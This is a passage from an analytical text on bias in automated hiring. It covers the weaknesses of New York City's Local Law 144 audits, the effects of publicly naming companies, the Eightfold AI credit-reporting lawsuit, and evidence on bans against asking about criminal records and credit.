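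Outsiders' uncertainty about whether a firm has results to publish undermines the main economic argument for voluntary disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that firms with good results will publish them, and that buyers will then suspect the firms that stay silent. Firms with average results will publish too, to avoid being grouped with the worst, until only the worst are silent. The argument works only if outsiders know that a silent firm has results.

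Suppose that, of 100 employers, 60 use no covered software, 20 have good audits and 20 have bad ones. If only the 20 with good audits publish them, 80 employers publish nothing, and one in four of those has a bad audit. If the city published a list of the 40 employers that use covered software, anyone could identify the 20 with bad audits by checking which employers on the list hadn't published one.

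Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients that a city fine is less dangerous than publishing evidence of a disparity that claimants could use.

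The chance of a fine was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

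The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be changing. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to consumer and worker protection in general under a new commissioner. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department has begun its own investigations and issued its first fines under the law, but names no employers and gives no amounts. If Mills is right, more employers will probably publish audits, though the law would still not require them to correct any bias the audits show.

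### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report, though the law does not cover all such software.

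In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This may be consistent with the nine low ratios in 386 that the students found. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being low and the low ones are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. An employer that publishes a long table of ratios will therefore often have a low one in it, and readers need the number of applicants in each group to tell whether it means much.

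The ratios also leave out people whose race or sex the employer does not know, which affected 83% of the audits. Suppose an employer selects 50% of applicants from group A and 45 of the 100 applicants it knows to be from group B, a ratio of 0.90. It also has 40 applicants of unknown race. If all 40 were from B and the employer rejected them, B's selection rate would be 45 / 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were from B and the employer selected them, the ratio would be 1.21.

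Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because the missing applicants would all have to come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Many reports also reveal little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, and reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer, just as it hid disparities in individual positions in the pymetrics data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random,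 so the results could not show how the software treats real people.

The most serious flaw may be in the measure itself. For software that scores applicants, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In the earlier model of accurate statistical discrimination, both groups had an average estimated productivity of 60, but the estimates for group B were bunched more closely around that average. The employer hired people with estimates of at least 70, and at that cut-off the ratio of group B's hiring rate to group A's was 0.60. Half of each group would be above the median, so an honest auditor who followed the rules would report a ratio of 1.00 and miss the whole disparity.

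The city's rules also give auditors wide discretion over how they access the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor labelled its results as passes even where race or sex was missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had recorded a fail.

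Even with an accurate ratio, an operator does not know which decisions to reconsider. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time after replacing details closely linked to race, sex or age with those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, a person should review the case. In Barach's tests, reviewers found 55% of the people harmed by checking the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest, compared with 6% when they chose cases by group membership. At those rates, if 400 people were harmed in 10,000 decisions, a team that could review 500 cases would find 220 of those people instead of 24.

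These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach counted people as harmed if their decision changed in this same procedure. The data came from a census and reoffending scores, not from hiring. Correcting the flagged decisions also left a disparity, since qualifications such as education carry some information about group membership. But after an unfavorable audit, an employer could use the method to list rejected applicants to reconsider, which Local Law 144 does not require.

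### When researchers name companies

Publicity has sometimes led to much faster correction. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. All three products misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

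Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same companies in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos to the audit. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and these made far fewer errors on the audit's photographs. The software at Amazon and Kairos was about as inaccurate as the three companies' old versions, which suggests that the improvement did not simply reflect progress across the industry. This comparison is not an experiment, because nobody chose the companies at random or tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. The three companies may also have tuned their software to do well on those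 photographs.

The conditions for correction were unusually favourable. The fault was that the software made wrong predictions, so correcting it improved the product for customers. Anyone with the photographs could repeat the test, and customers could compare rival products. Later withdrawals are harder to credit to the audit. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software, but both did so during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

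In 2024, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters named and graded 97 large American companies on how differently they treated applicants with typically Black and typically white names. The grades came from the researchers' experiment with 83,000 invented applications, which Bommasani and Bana used as a comparison and whose results were collected between 2019 and 2021. On average, employers contacted the white applicants about 9.5% more often, an adverse impact ratio of 0.91, so the average company passes the four-fifths test. The two worst performers fail it. They were the car dealer AutoNation, at 43% (a ratio of 0.70), and Genuine Parts Company, which sells car parts, at 33% (0.75).

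The rankings show where attention could do the most good, since about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But the rankings are uncertain, because Kline, Rose and Walters sent each company at most about a thousand applications, and few applicants of any race got a reply. The researchers therefore grouped companies into broad grades instead of relying on an exact order.

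Genuine Parts told the New York Times that it was always evaluating its practices. There appears to be no published re-test of the named companies, so nobody outside them knows whether the rankings changed how they hire. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect than in Gender Shades. The applications were at least three years old when the names came out, so companies could easily reply that the results were out of date. Many local managers made the decisions, and a head office cannot correct those with a new version of a product. The researchers found smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised hiring, so a named company could try centralising its own.

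An employer also has less to lose from bad publicity than a software developer does. If bad publicity costs a developer 2% of its $50 million in annual sales, it loses $1 million, which would justify spending $0.5 million on a correction. If an employer gets 140 applications per vacancy and the same publicity deters 10% of applicants, it still has 126. R is even smaller when nobody outside the organization knows of the fault, as with the British police's face-search software before its bias became public.

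### Showing applicants their own files

Published audits describe groups, but an applicant may want to know what information an employer's software produces about them. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, in January 2026 to try to establish a right to that information. In the *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, they allege that Eightfold gathers data such as social media profiles, location and internet activity, and scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers typically look only at high-scoring applicants.

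Kistler and Bhaumik base their claim on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports used in decisions about jobs as well as loans. The act defines a consumer reporting agency as a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports. An agency must follow rules on accuracy and disclosure, and must let people see their files and dispute mistakes. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that applicants got none of these protections.

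Eightfold denies this. In April 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software that employers use for their own internal purposes (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, it added that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Polenberg's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that a law written for reporting agencies should not apply to companies that build tools, and that legislators should settle the matter. The case was still undecided when Mills described it in October.

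Whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency depends largely on where its information comes from. Under guidance that the US consumer finance regulator issued in 2024, a developer could count as one if it produced scores using data from other customers or public sources. The regulator withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the law without it. Kistler and Bhaumik quote Eightfold's marketing, which describes analysing public sources and more than a billion people's profiles. But a developer can train a model on a billion profiles and still score an applicant only on the CV they submitted. Their case is stronger if Eightfold added outside information about the applicants.

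According to National Law Review, the claimants need only show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the scores are biased, and the law allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million. A developer could avoid that liability without changing its model by sending notices and copies of reports. If that cost $2 per applicant, the total would be $2 million.

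Access to files should help most with mistakes about individuals. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with researchers' help. About one in five had an error that a reporting agency then corrected, and 5% had an error serious enough to mean worse loan terms. An applicant could similarly discover that a screening system had missed a degree or confused them with somebody else. Correcting the record helps that applicant but does not change how the system treats the next one.

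Many applicants' files together might show a disparity between groups that a single file cannot. If 2,000 applicants shared their scores, ages and qualifications, a statistician could start the kind of analysis for which the claimants in Mobley v. Workday have struggled to get data. Because the volunteers might have unusually bad results, the analysis would not prove discrimination, but it would give a court a reason to order the full records.

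### Withholding information from employers

Another remedy is to deny employers information that they misuse. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Several states also restrict employers' use of credit reports. The aim is to help people with a criminal record or bad debts, who are disproportionately Black, get an interview.

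The theory of statistical discrimination predicts that barring employers from asking about criminal records can hurt applicants who have none. Suppose an employer expects to gain $10,000 from hiring someone without a record and to lose $30,000 from hiring someone with one. It believes that 10% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B have records, and that applicants are otherwise identical. If it can ask, it accepts the 90% of A and the 70% of B who have no record. If it cannot ask, an average applicant from A is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $30,000, or $6,000, and one from B is worth −$2,000, so it rejects everyone from B, including the 70% without a record.

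An employer that followed these figures would accept everyone from A and nobody from B. The ban would help people from A who have a record, but it would not help people from B who have one, and it would exclude everyone from B who doesn't. Using race this way is illegal, but an employer can do it without admitting it, and may not realise it is doing so.

To test bans on asking job applicants about criminal records, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the bans took effect. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more afterwards. The adverse impact ratio, here the Black callback rate divided by the white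 rate, fell from about 0.93 to 0.70.

Agan and Starr think that employers acted on an overestimate of how many Black applicants have convictions. In the example, suppose the employer believes that 30% of applicants from B have records, but the true figure is 20%. An average applicant from B is then worth $2,000, and the employer loses money by rejecting the group. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, and telling the employer the true figure might reduce it, although some employers discount evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

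Agan and Starr's evidence that bans can widen the gap in callbacks is stronger than the evidence that bans reduce Black employment overall. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that bans reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. After Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the recorded dates of the laws, one survey still showed a similar fall, but a larger one showed no clear effect. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that bans raised employment in high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%, while Evan Rose found that a Seattle law made almost no difference to people with records. Most employers can still check records later in hiring, which may explain why some studies find so little change.

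Bans on credit checks can cause harm even when employers' beliefs are accurate. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that such bans lowered Black job seekers' job-finding rate by about 3 percentage points, and that Black workers hired afterwards were about 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. They attribute this mainly to the quality of the remaining information, since they estimate that interviews and other screening methods are about 60% noisier for Black applicants than for white ones, measured by the standard deviation of the error.

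That difference is large enough to matter in the Phelps model. If the standard deviation of productivity is 10 and that of the error is 5 for white applicants, the reliability of the score is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.80. Raising the error by 60%, to 8, lowers the reliability to 100 / (100 + 64), or 0.61. A good credit report had been one way for a capable Black applicant to overcome the penalty for a noisy score.

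Joshua Ballance, Robert Clifford and Shoag found that bans on credit checks increased employment in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers and people under 22, whom legislators had also meant to help, did relatively worse.

Withholding information from employers is less risky when that information is a poor predictor of job performance. Removing names from CVs eliminated nearly all of the gender gap in the Japanese test of language models, and employers have little reason to look for a substitute for a name. But an employer that can no longer see criminal records or credit reports still wants the information it thought they provided. Similarly, a trained system can give more weight to addresses or gaps in employment once its developer has removed the forbidden input.

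### Getting the information to someone who can use it

These measures inform different people and change different terms in the correction condition, V + pL + R > C.

| Measure | Who learns something | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential test | The operator | Shows whether V is positive, if the test measures performance as well as selection rates |
| Published audit | Buyers, applicants and regulators | Raises p and R if the results are bad |
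| Naming companies | Customers and the public | Raises R |
| Access to files | The applicant | Corrects individual errors, and raises pL for operators that hide files |
| Ban on a question | Nobody, and the employer learns less | Lowers the value of the employer's decisions if the information was useful |

Local Law 144 relies heavily on applicants, who can't easily use the published audits. To act on an audit, they have to find it, understand a table of ratios and then give up the chance of a job. The students looked at 19 pages on average in unsuccessful searches for audits, and none of the reports they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An employer choosing between two products could make better use of the same figures, but only if they came from comparable jobs and used a realistic cut-off.

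Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep old and new audits in one public collection. Each audit would identify the software version and when the data was collected. A regulator could then follow one product across employers and see whether a low ratio improved the next year. When the researchers tried this themselves, they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

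Collecting audits would not reveal the employers that never commission one. To find them, a city could require every large employer to file a short annual statement naming its screening software and stating whether the law covers it. In the example of 100 employers, inspectors could then concentrate on the 20 that use covered software and have published nothing. An employer that wrongly claimed an exemption would have made a false statement, and proving that is easier than working out why an employer has no audit on its website.

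New York City is still gathering basic facts. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated decision tools affect employees. A study of rejected applicants would be harder, because the city would first have to learn which employers had used software to reject them.
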